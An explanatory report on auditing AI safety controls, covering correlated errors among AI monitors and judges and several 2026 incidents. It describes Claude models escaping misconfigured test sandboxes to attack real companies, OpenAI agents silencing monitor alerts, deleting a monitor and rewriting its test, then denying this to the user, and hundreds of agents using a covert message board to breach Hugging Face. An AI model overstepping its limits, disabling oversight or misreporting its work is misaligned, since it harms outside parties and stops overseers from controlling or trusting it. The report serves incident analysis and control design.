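*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared origins.

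Models used as judges show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above 2.6.

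The newest models may be worse in this respect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety-related answers, the correlation was 0.60. For comparison, two copies of one small model differing only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, though on a larger set of items.

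These correlations can be turned into joint miss rates. For two monitors with the same miss rate *p* and correlation *ρ*, the joint rate is *p*² + *ρ*·*p*·(1 − *p*). If each monitor misses 10%, the results are:

| Pair of monitors | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A frontier and a small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Average pair among ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 2.9% |
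| Average pair among nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Frontier models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Identical | 1 | 10.0% |

The table is a rough guide because the experiments measured wrong judgements of all kinds, not missed warnings specifically. Still, a joint rate of 6% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.59 in the beta-factor formula, far above the range for well-designed equipment, so assuming a *b* of 0.2 for two leading models is probably too optimistic.

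A much weaker monitor can be about as good a partner as a strong one, as long as it fails on different cases. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges were wrong about 11% of the time on average and small ones about 34%, but the correlation between the two groups was low. Based on these averages, two frontier judges would both be wrong in roughly 5% of cases, and so would a frontier judge paired with a small one. The weaker monitor would presumably raise many more false alarms.

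*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a possible way to choose such a partner. The study used file compression to measure how much two models' writing had in common beyond its meaning, then checked how often the models failed together on ten unrelated benchmarks. Across 38 models, the most dissimilar pairs scored about half as high for shared failure as the most similar pairs. The link was weak after allowing for meaning and ability (a rank correlation of −0.22), so the method could help draw up a shortlist but does not replace measuring the errors themselves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating that measurement whenever a model changes.

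Even two models with uncorrelated errors will fail together if they receive the same misleading input. So will a filter and a human reviewer, such as an insurance adjuster who reads only a model's summary of a claim. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that models checking against the same specification will share its faults, however many models there are. If the hospital's written definition of "urgent" leaves out swollen calves, the sorter and the checker can both be wrong even when they follow it perfectly.

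The best protection is a second control that uses different evidence from the first. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protection channels that rely on different physical quantities, technologies or signal paths. The hospital could use the operating schedule to send a nurse every message from a patient who had surgery in the past two weeks, regardless of the message's content. This rule would miss most urgent messages, because most come from patients who have not had recent surgery, but it would have caught the message about the swollen calf. Littlewood shows that if designers deliberately make two channels differ in this way, the pair can in theory do better than independent ones, because the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other.

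### Whether more layers make a system safer

The case for defence in depth is that every available safeguard for AI has flaws. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Layers help even when they are far from independent. If the errors of the hospital's two models had a correlation of 0.56, as the three frontier models' errors did, the pair would miss 6% of urgent messages, compared with 10% for one model alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Layers can also do different jobs. A sandbox may not stop a model from attempting something harmful, but it limits the damage if the other safeguards fail.

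Critics could object that extra layers make people careless. A nurse who knows that two models have already screened a message may skim it, and engineers may tolerate a weaker sorter because the checker is there. Extra layers also add settings, dependencies and false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of the hospital's 4,900 daily non-urgent messages, nurses receive 245 false alarms a day from one model and up to 490 from two. Managers then have a reason to make both models less sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that testing controls together can reveal weaknesses in components that work correctly on their own.

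Kohli found that the best single judge did about as well as the panel of nine, or better. This counts against majority voting, in which poor judges can outvote a good one. This objection matters less for the hospital, where either model can send a message to a nurse.

The more the layers share, the less carelessness it takes to cancel the benefit. With *b* = 0.2, each model's miss rate would have to rise from 10% to about 27% before the pair did worse than one careful model. With a correlation of 0.56, a rise to 16% would be enough. The objection is therefore weak against layers that work in different ways but quite strong against two similar models.

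Complexity is a reason to test the layers both separately and together. The PCAOB lets auditors skip testing redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective, as it is in a layered design. If the checker stopped running and nobody noticed, the hospital's miss rate would rise from 2.6% to 10%, but the sorter's records would look the same.

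## Safeguards that were missing, misconfigured or switched off

A control can fail to protect people without breaking down. For example, the hospital uses a checker, a model that reviews messages marked routine. The hospital group might take over a clinic and connect it to the sorter but not to the checker, so the control never applies to the clinic's patients. Engineers might install the checker properly but send its alerts to a test inbox. Or the checker might work for a year, until an engineer moves the message system to new servers but not the checker. The hospital's list of controls would still include the checker in all three cases.

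The auditor has to look in a different place for each fault. To find the clinic that the checker doesn't cover, the auditor compares the inventory of systems with the systems that actually send messages to the checker. The wrong inbox appears only in the live settings, because the paperwork records the intended inbox. The loss of the checker should show up in the change history, along with the date protection stopped. Test results from before that date are genuine, but they aren't evidence for the whole year.

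Anthropic and OpenAI had failures of all these kinds in 2026, and both companies published accounts of them.

### Sealed test environments with an open connection

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine on the network. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters and monitoring that come with its released models, to see what the model can do without them. The sandbox is therefore almost the only safeguard keeping the exercise away from real systems.

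In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet. Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests, had supplied the environments. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online.

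In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic described all four in September:

| Model | Runs | What it did outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
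| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

The Opus 4.6 run took place in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other incidents dated from April, three months before the search. Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the activity.

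Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about it. It did not explain in July which company was supposed to close the connection. When two companies share a control, each can easily assume the other is looking after it. A named control owner at either company might have prevented this.

The seven runs in the table also understate how often the control was not working. Anthropic counted only the runs in which a model broke into something, but every run in an environment that should have been sealed and wasn't is a deviation, even if the model never went online.

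The sentence about internet access in the prompt probably made matters worse. It described a control, but nobody had checked that the description was true. The models mostly treated the real companies they came across as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures and later gave more weight to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Under either explanation, the environment should have been sealed.

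### One layer where there should have been several

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had also been running a company-wide security programme since April and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Under the programme, it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and expanded its monitoring of agents used inside the company. But the programme overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

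A live monitor that raised an alert at the first unexpected connection would have left plenty of time to stop the run before the package was published. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at around its 30th action and published the package more than 1,300 actions later, at around its 1,400th.

Anthropic later tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its released models would have blocked all three, but they would also have blocked the exercises themselves, since they react to instructions to attack a system. Anthropic's new blocking monitors, which look for attempts to probe a sandbox and for unexpected internet access, caught the behaviour reliably. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in future incidents, because Anthropic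 built them after it knew what had happened.

Another monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the most serious incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it also read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that affected the hospital's sorter and checker, because the same misleading account reached both the system and its monitor.

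The January incident involved a second misconfigured control. The Opus 4.6 model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort because it could no longer finish the task. The abort command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. Unable to stop, the model looked for other ways to reach its target, then started exploring and broke into the outside machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. The session ended only when it had used up its budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Testing the abort command in a harmless run could have revealed the fault.

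### What Anthropic now requires before an evaluation

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations. It has since asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic also follows. By default, the sandbox must have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model being tested. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation, because a sandbox that was sealed for the last test may have changed since.

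Before a run, the partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The partner should confirm that the exercise is solvable too, since agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. This check seems well targeted, because in three of the four incidents the model had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to real ones. But it would not have helped in January, because the model broke the target during the run.

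The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. It must phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured. A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and end the run if the model leaves the permitted scope.

Some evaluations need internet access, so these rules cannot seal them off. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access in a test where the model took unauthorised actions, an incident Anthropic's August post also covers. Checking the connection for misconfiguration would have found nothing wrong. For such tests, Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

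For the four incidents in the table, a simple check would have been to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the run began. The run should start only if that attempt fails. The tester has to repeat the attempt from every machine the model can use, and with any login details the exercise supplies, because Anthropic's models did not all get online in the same way. Reading transcripts is a poor substitute. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six harmful runs the company found in July.

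In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should test their controls before using them and, before restarting agents after an incident, confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also want companies to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations", as quoted in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In an ordinary office, a wrong setting may do no harm for years because nobody comes across it, but an agent that tries thousands of actions in search of a solution is much more likely to find it.

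### The agent that silenced its alerts

Anthropic's sandboxes were misconfigured before the models ran in them. In two cases at OpenAI from October 2026, the agents changed the safeguards themselves. Both cases involved misalignment monitors, which watch for AI models acting against the intentions of the people they work for. OpenAI described the cases on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

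The fullest press account is Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. On October 3, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything in Slack while searching. While the agent was working, the monitor on its software pipeline stalled. The agent first concluded that the ban on posting did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent handling part of the job agreed and warned against silencing the alerts.

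The main agent then reversed itself and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The subagent emptied the alert recipient lists and changed the pipeline so that it could save results only if the alerts were off. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but omitted the important change.

The monitor kept running and recording its findings, so an auditor who asked whether it was switched on, or who opened its log, would have found a control that seemed to be operating. The fault lay between the monitor and the security team. A seeded test would have exposed it. In such a test, the tester plants a harmless violation that should set off an alert, then asks the security team whether anyone received it. Checking only that the monitor recorded the violation would have missed the fault.

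### The agent that removed a monitor and rewrote its test

In the second case, which OpenAI dates to October 6, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy the code that serves a model's answers from a reference version, without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra handed the job to a subagent but told it to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, which turned an absolute rule into a matter of judgement. The reference code had no monitor, and both agents took that as permission to remove the user's monitor.

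Removing the monitor should have set off another control, an automatic test that ran whenever someone changed the code and was meant to guarantee monitoring. The agents replaced it with a test that required the monitor to be absent. Putting the monitor back would then have made the tests fail, and an auditor who accepted passing tests as evidence would have wrongly concluded that the monitor was in place.

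Astra reported that the work was done and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company argues that companies should treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim, not as evidence, and should keep their records where the agent cannot reach them. The same caution applies to a person who has just changed a system, but a false answer from an agent may be harder to notice if the user has stopped reading the code.

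Missing, misconfigured or disabled safeguards can be found by comparing live settings with an approved copy. That copy must be stored where the AI agent cannot change it, and must cover the tests as well as the monitor. In a company where agents change code all day, comparing every setting would produce too many differences for anyone to read. It would be more useful to check a short list covering which monitors are running, who receives their alerts, where their logs go and which tests protect them. Any difference on that list should need approval from someone who did not make the change.

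### Why the agents did it, and what OpenAI plans to change

In both cases the agents considered whether to preserve monitoring and then "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" it, as OpenAI put it in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, but it has two candidates. One is what it calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes through any obstacle to finishing its task, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The other is that the models have some tendency to evade monitoring in particular.

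It plans to run paired evaluations, replay the agents from the same point to see how often they repeat the behavior, and examine the models' internal activity. A pair might, for example, give an agent two equally inconvenient obstacles, one a monitor and the other ordinary software. If the agent removed the monitor more often, over-persistence alone could not explain the difference.

An agent's motive for removing a monitor matters a good deal to anyone judging how far to rely on monitoring, though it makes no difference to the engineer who restores the monitor. Over-persistent agents would remove monitors more or less wherever monitors got in the way, and a company could reduce the problem by making its monitors less likely to stall. Agents that tended to evade monitoring would be most likely to remove it when they were doing something a monitor would flag. A sample of ordinary runs might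 then show monitoring in place nearly all the time but reveal little about the runs that contained such behavior.

OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. The agent was still monitored, but the new software ran unmonitored from the start, and a log of the agent's own activity would not have shown what that software did. To find such gaps, an auditor could compare the computing system's list of running workloads with the list of workloads that send data to a monitor.

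Some gaps came from decisions about which systems were worth monitoring. OpenAI had said in August that it focused its monitoring especially on internal use of its leading models and on their reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model is rewarded for good results. It considered these the highest-risk areas. It had also not required misalignment monitoring for models about as capable as GPT-6 Luna, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. Both choices are defensible when resources are short, but a company making them should record which systems it left out and why. Otherwise, people may take "we monitor our models" to mean all of them.

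OpenAI's first fix was to give Auto-Review specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Auto-Review is an automated reviewer that the company already requires for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures, but neither of the October runs stopped automatically. More specific instructions may well help, but they still rely on Auto-Review to recognise a harmful change among many ordinary ones.

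OpenAI's other plan looks stronger. The company will require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and will automatically terminate workloads that fall short. Nobody would have to work out why an agent changed a setting, because a workload without adequate monitoring could not keep running. But if the termination system only confirms that a safety case exists for the category, a workload whose monitor has gone missing could still pass, so the system would also have to check the running software.

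People usually object that such rules stop useful work. OpenAI wrote in August that a significant number of workloads remained paused until it could move them to environments that met its new security requirements. The delays also give people, and apparently agents, a reason to look for a way around the control. The Sol agent turned to the alerts after a stalled monitor had interrupted its work. Even so, stopping the work makes somebody notice that a monitor is missing, which documentation can't do. If everything runs as usual without the monitor, or a little faster, nobody has a reason to report the problem.

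### Controls that wear away unnoticed

Some failures fall between these extremes. Nobody removes the control, and no single mistake explains its loss. In one case, Anthropic discovered in spring 2026 that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the reasoning its models write out before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep this text out of training because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good might learn to hide its real reasoning, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful.

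It traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. It also found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and tasks needing a human decision had started to arrive faster than the available people could fix them.

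In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the software. Environments and rewards must now follow an agreed specification, with technical measures meant to make accidental training on reasoning less likely. Every repaired environment needed recertification before reuse. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, but the faults included broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, so the figure does not measure how common the reasoning leak was.

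Correcting the setting stops further leakage but does not undo what a model has already learned. The nearest thing to a corrective control is to return to an earlier saved version, as Anthropic did in February when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. That works only if somebody notices the problem early enough that the saved version is unaffected and the loss of later work is acceptable. Engineers could catch this kind of leak much sooner with a small test. They would put a unique phrase in the reasoning of a trial run and search for it in the material that the training system scores or learns from. Finding the phrase there would show that the separation had failed.

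A control can also become inadequate because the thing it guards has changed. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 40 capture-the-flag challenges. In July 2026, it acknowledged that a test network had looked low-risk because it contained only fictional companies. By then, the models it was putting in such networks could work for more than a day and break into real companies. An open connection that might have mattered little in 2025 had become dangerous, even though nobody had changed the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system in which its models run.

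Safeguards at ordinary companies can also become less effective when a vendor updates a model or staff find a new use for it. Suppose a company's filter catches 95% of the prohibited text that a rented model writes. The vendor then updates the model, which starts to phrase things differently, and the filter catches only 70%. If the model writes 1,000 prohibited passages a month, 300 now get through instead of 50. Comparing the filter's live settings with the approved ones would not reveal the decline, because the settings have not changed.

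A new use can have the same effect. If the home insurer started using its claims tool for car insurance, the weekly accuracy test would keep passing on home claims, but nobody would be measuring the tool's accuracy on car claims. The two-person rule for changes to the prompt or model might not apply, since staff could send car claims to the tool without changing any setting.

There is still little guidance on these problems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, and its report, NIST (2026), records repeated calls for more guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at another NIST workshop in May 2026 stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models, data sources and outside suppliers. They also wanted contracts to set out vendors' responsibilities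 more clearly.

When a company tests a control, it should record the model version, data sources and uses that the test covered. Each month, someone should compare that record with what is live and repeat the test if anything differs. A vendor may change the model without saying so, so the company should also run, on a schedule, a fixed set of prompts that have drawn prohibited text from the model before. It should check by hand which of the new answers are prohibited, then count how many of those the filter catches. With 100 prohibited answers, the count would drop from about 95 to about 70 after the update, a fall far too large to be due to chance.

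## Alarms that were raised and not acted on

A monitoring control works only if the monitor records a sign of trouble and someone sees the alert, understands it, has the authority to stop the system, and stops it. Even with a good monitor, the control fails if any of the later steps does.

If each of the five steps works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the company stops a dangerous run in only 59% of cases (0.9^5). A monitor that catches 99% of violations would raise the figure to about 65%, and a perfect monitor would raise it to about 66%. A company that reports only its monitor's recall, the share of true violations that the monitor catches, therefore leaves out most of the ways the control can fail. Each step also adds delay.

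OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best documented example. People at OpenAI had noticed warning signs for weeks, and the company later published a timeline that gives the times of many events to the minute.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The break-in happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The models worked as agents in sandboxes. They were not supposed to reach the internet freely, but they could download software packages through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on that service in May. On May 26, agents used it to get onto the internet without permission.

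Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that models it was testing were exploiting a software flaw to get online. An internal team noticed at around the same time, but OpenAI has not explained whom the team told.

On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and they kept using it until July 4, when their activity overloaded the service and it went down.

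The outage set off another alert on July 5. Responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went online early on July 6, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. (The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under July 8 as well, but the technical report is more detailed.) By that afternoon they also had a new message board.

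The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, looking for answers to their evaluation tasks. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

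Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

The alert that led to a full response came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, after the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems and the security tool detected unusual activity there. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. They connected the runs to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

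| Warning | Date | Days before the break-in began | Days before the full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get online without permission, and a team notices at around that time | May 26 | 46 | 54 |
| Alert about scanning inside the network | June 27 | 14 | 22 |
| Alert after the outage | July 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | July 16 | None (5 days after) | 3 |

The days before the break-in matter more than the 54-day figure, because a response after July 13 could no longer protect Hugging Face. Three warnings came early enough, two of them from automated tools that worked. The responders who followed up the June alert correctly identified the evaluation behind it.

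The five-and-a-half-hour delay on July 19 also did harm. At 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents were reading stored passwords and keys from OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 of these secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. The alert came early enough that a faster response could have prevented this.

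### Monitors that did not cover the evaluations

OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and training. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning along with its actions, did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, adds that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default. OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

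OpenAI has since tested its current monitors on records of the incident and reports that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is a good reason to extend the monitors' coverage. But the June alert reached responders fourteen days before the break-in, and they let the evaluation continue. A page from the monitors would have helped only if responders had acted on it. The monitors' main advantage may be that they show what an agent is trying to do, while a network alert shows only unusual traffic.

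### Knowledge that did not reach the people deciding

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board on July 5, or did not see what it meant that agents were communicating. Yet one team had seen agents using it in May, and on-call responders had described it on June 27, eight days earlier. The leaders thought they were dealing with a compromised service. Had they understood that agents had been working together to get around restrictions for at least six weeks, they would have had much more reason to keep the evaluations paused.

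Responders therefore blocked the routes they knew about and restricted the requests that agents could make to the service. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, but OpenAI describes that as a side effect. Nobody had dealt with the agents' habit of looking for such channels, and some of the agents in the July evaluations had been trained while the old board and the internet access were available. Evaluations resumed before anyone had established that the repair would hold.

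A team that sees a model cross a boundary may not think of it as a security incident, especially if nothing breaks. The observation then stays in a chat channel or a researcher's notes. A company can reduce this risk by requiring staff to record every unauthorised connection in one shared register, even harmless ones, and requiring responders to search the register before they close an incident or restart a system. With such a register, a search for the package service's name on July 5 should have brought up both earlier observations.

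An auditor can test whether warnings get passed on by asking research teams what odd behaviour they remember from the past few months, then checking how much of it reached the people who respond to incidents.

### Who could stop a run

What went wrong with the June 27 decision is less clear, because OpenAI has not published the rules its on-call staff were following or their reasons. It has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Those promises suggest that nobody had properly settled these matters beforehand, although OpenAI has not said so outright.

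The staff may instead have had enough authority but misjudged the danger. Models in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so an alert about suspicious scanning can look like the evaluation working as intended. Monitoring any test of hacking ability has this serious weakness, because almost everything the model does would be alarming elsewhere. Responders need the same written list of permitted targets and actions that Anthropic now requires in its prompts. They can then check whether the activity is on the list, which is much easier than judging whether it looks dangerous.

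The two explanations call for different fixes. If the on-call staff lacked authority, the company should give a named person the power to stop a run without asking anyone. A paper on the incident summarised on the page for SANS's *SEC536*, a security training course, calls this pre-authorised shutdown authority. If the staff had the authority and used it badly, they needed criteria for using it. They may well have needed both the authority and the criteria.

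June 27 was a Saturday, and the alerts of July 5 and July 19 both came on a Sunday. Three dates are too few to prove a pattern, but on-call staff often work alone at weekends, and an engineer who would have to wake a director to stop an expensive run has a strong reason to wait until Monday. An auditor who tests stop authority only during office hours could miss this problem.

How the failure is classified also depends on what OpenAI's procedure required. If it required a stop whenever an agent moved through the network, letting the run continue was a deviation. If it left the decision to the staff's judgement, they may have followed it exactly, and the deficiency lay in the procedure's design, which retraining the staff would do little to fix.

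Critics of the June decision have the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed that month. Letting one more run continue was an understandable mistake if there were hundreds, but it is much harder to excuse if there were three. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day uses "should" instead of "could".

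Stopping a system can also take longer than deciding to stop it. Responders began shutting down ExploitGym on July 19, but OpenAI did not fully block new launches until July 20. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the model family behind most of the attack was shut down. On July 29, OpenAI found and shut down another version that was still running with little traffic. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

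### The 30-minute rule

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the company's main change to alert handling. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects concerning behaviour. If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

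On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run continues only if somebody can show that the alert is wrong, so a responder who is unsure or overworked has to pause it. If the rule had covered the July 19 alert and the page had gone out immediately, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

Even if the monitoring had rated that alert as severe, the outcome on June 27 might not have changed. A responder who believed that scanning was normal for a hacking evaluation could have called the alert a false positive within minutes. The rule should therefore count an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or was within the run's written permissions. A responder could not then dismiss an alert just because it came from a cyber evaluation.

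The rule is easy to audit. The population is every severe alert in the period, and for each one an auditor needs the time of the page, the time of the decision, any evidence that the alert was false, and the time of any pause. An alert that stayed unexplained for 50 minutes while the run continued is a deviation. The list of alerts should come from the monitoring system, not from the responders' tickets. The auditor should also read a sample of alerts rated just below severe, because a team tired of pausing its work could avoid most of the rule by rating fewer alerts as severe.

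### What needless stops cost

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring. It has not published a false positive rate, so outsiders cannot work out how often the 30-minute rule stops harmless work.

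In an invented example, a company monitors 50,000 runs a week, two of which involve a severe violation. The monitor catches both but also raises a severe alert on one harmless run in a thousand, which adds 50 false alerts. Responders clear 40 of these within half an hour and pause the other 10 runs, along with the two dangerous ones.

Ten needless pauses in 50,000 runs is a tiny loss. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above *c* / (*c* + *L*), where *c* is the loss from a needless pause and *L* is the loss from letting a dangerous run continue. If a breach causes 200 times as much loss as a needless pause, that threshold is about 0.5%, and one in six of the paused runs is dangerous. The estimate is least reliable for long training runs, where a pause can idle a large amount of hardware. Companies can lower *c* by saving a run's state so that it can resume from where it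 stopped.

The demand on staff time is a more serious concern. The company would page three teams 52 times a week. If one person from each team spent half an hour on every alert, that would take 78 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. If the alerts arrived evenly around the clock, two or three would come every night between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and 25 out of 26 would be false. After a few months, responders might clear alerts after only a glance.

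OpenAI is working on systems that end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert within a short time, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. An automatic stop does not depend on anyone being awake or willing to disturb a colleague. However, all 50 false alerts in the example would then halt a run, instead of 10, which would put managers under much more pressure to make the monitor less sensitive. Someone would also still have to decide when to restart. OpenAI's evaluations resumed two days after the July 5 alert, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

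### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many alarms stop responding to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. In Help Net Security's *The uptime questions every engineering leader should ask this week* (2026), Mattias Geniar, chief technology officer of the company Oh Dear, says he has repeatedly seen this in teams that keep websites and servers running. They monitor every detail and mark everything as urgent, until no one can tell from the alerts what is urgent.

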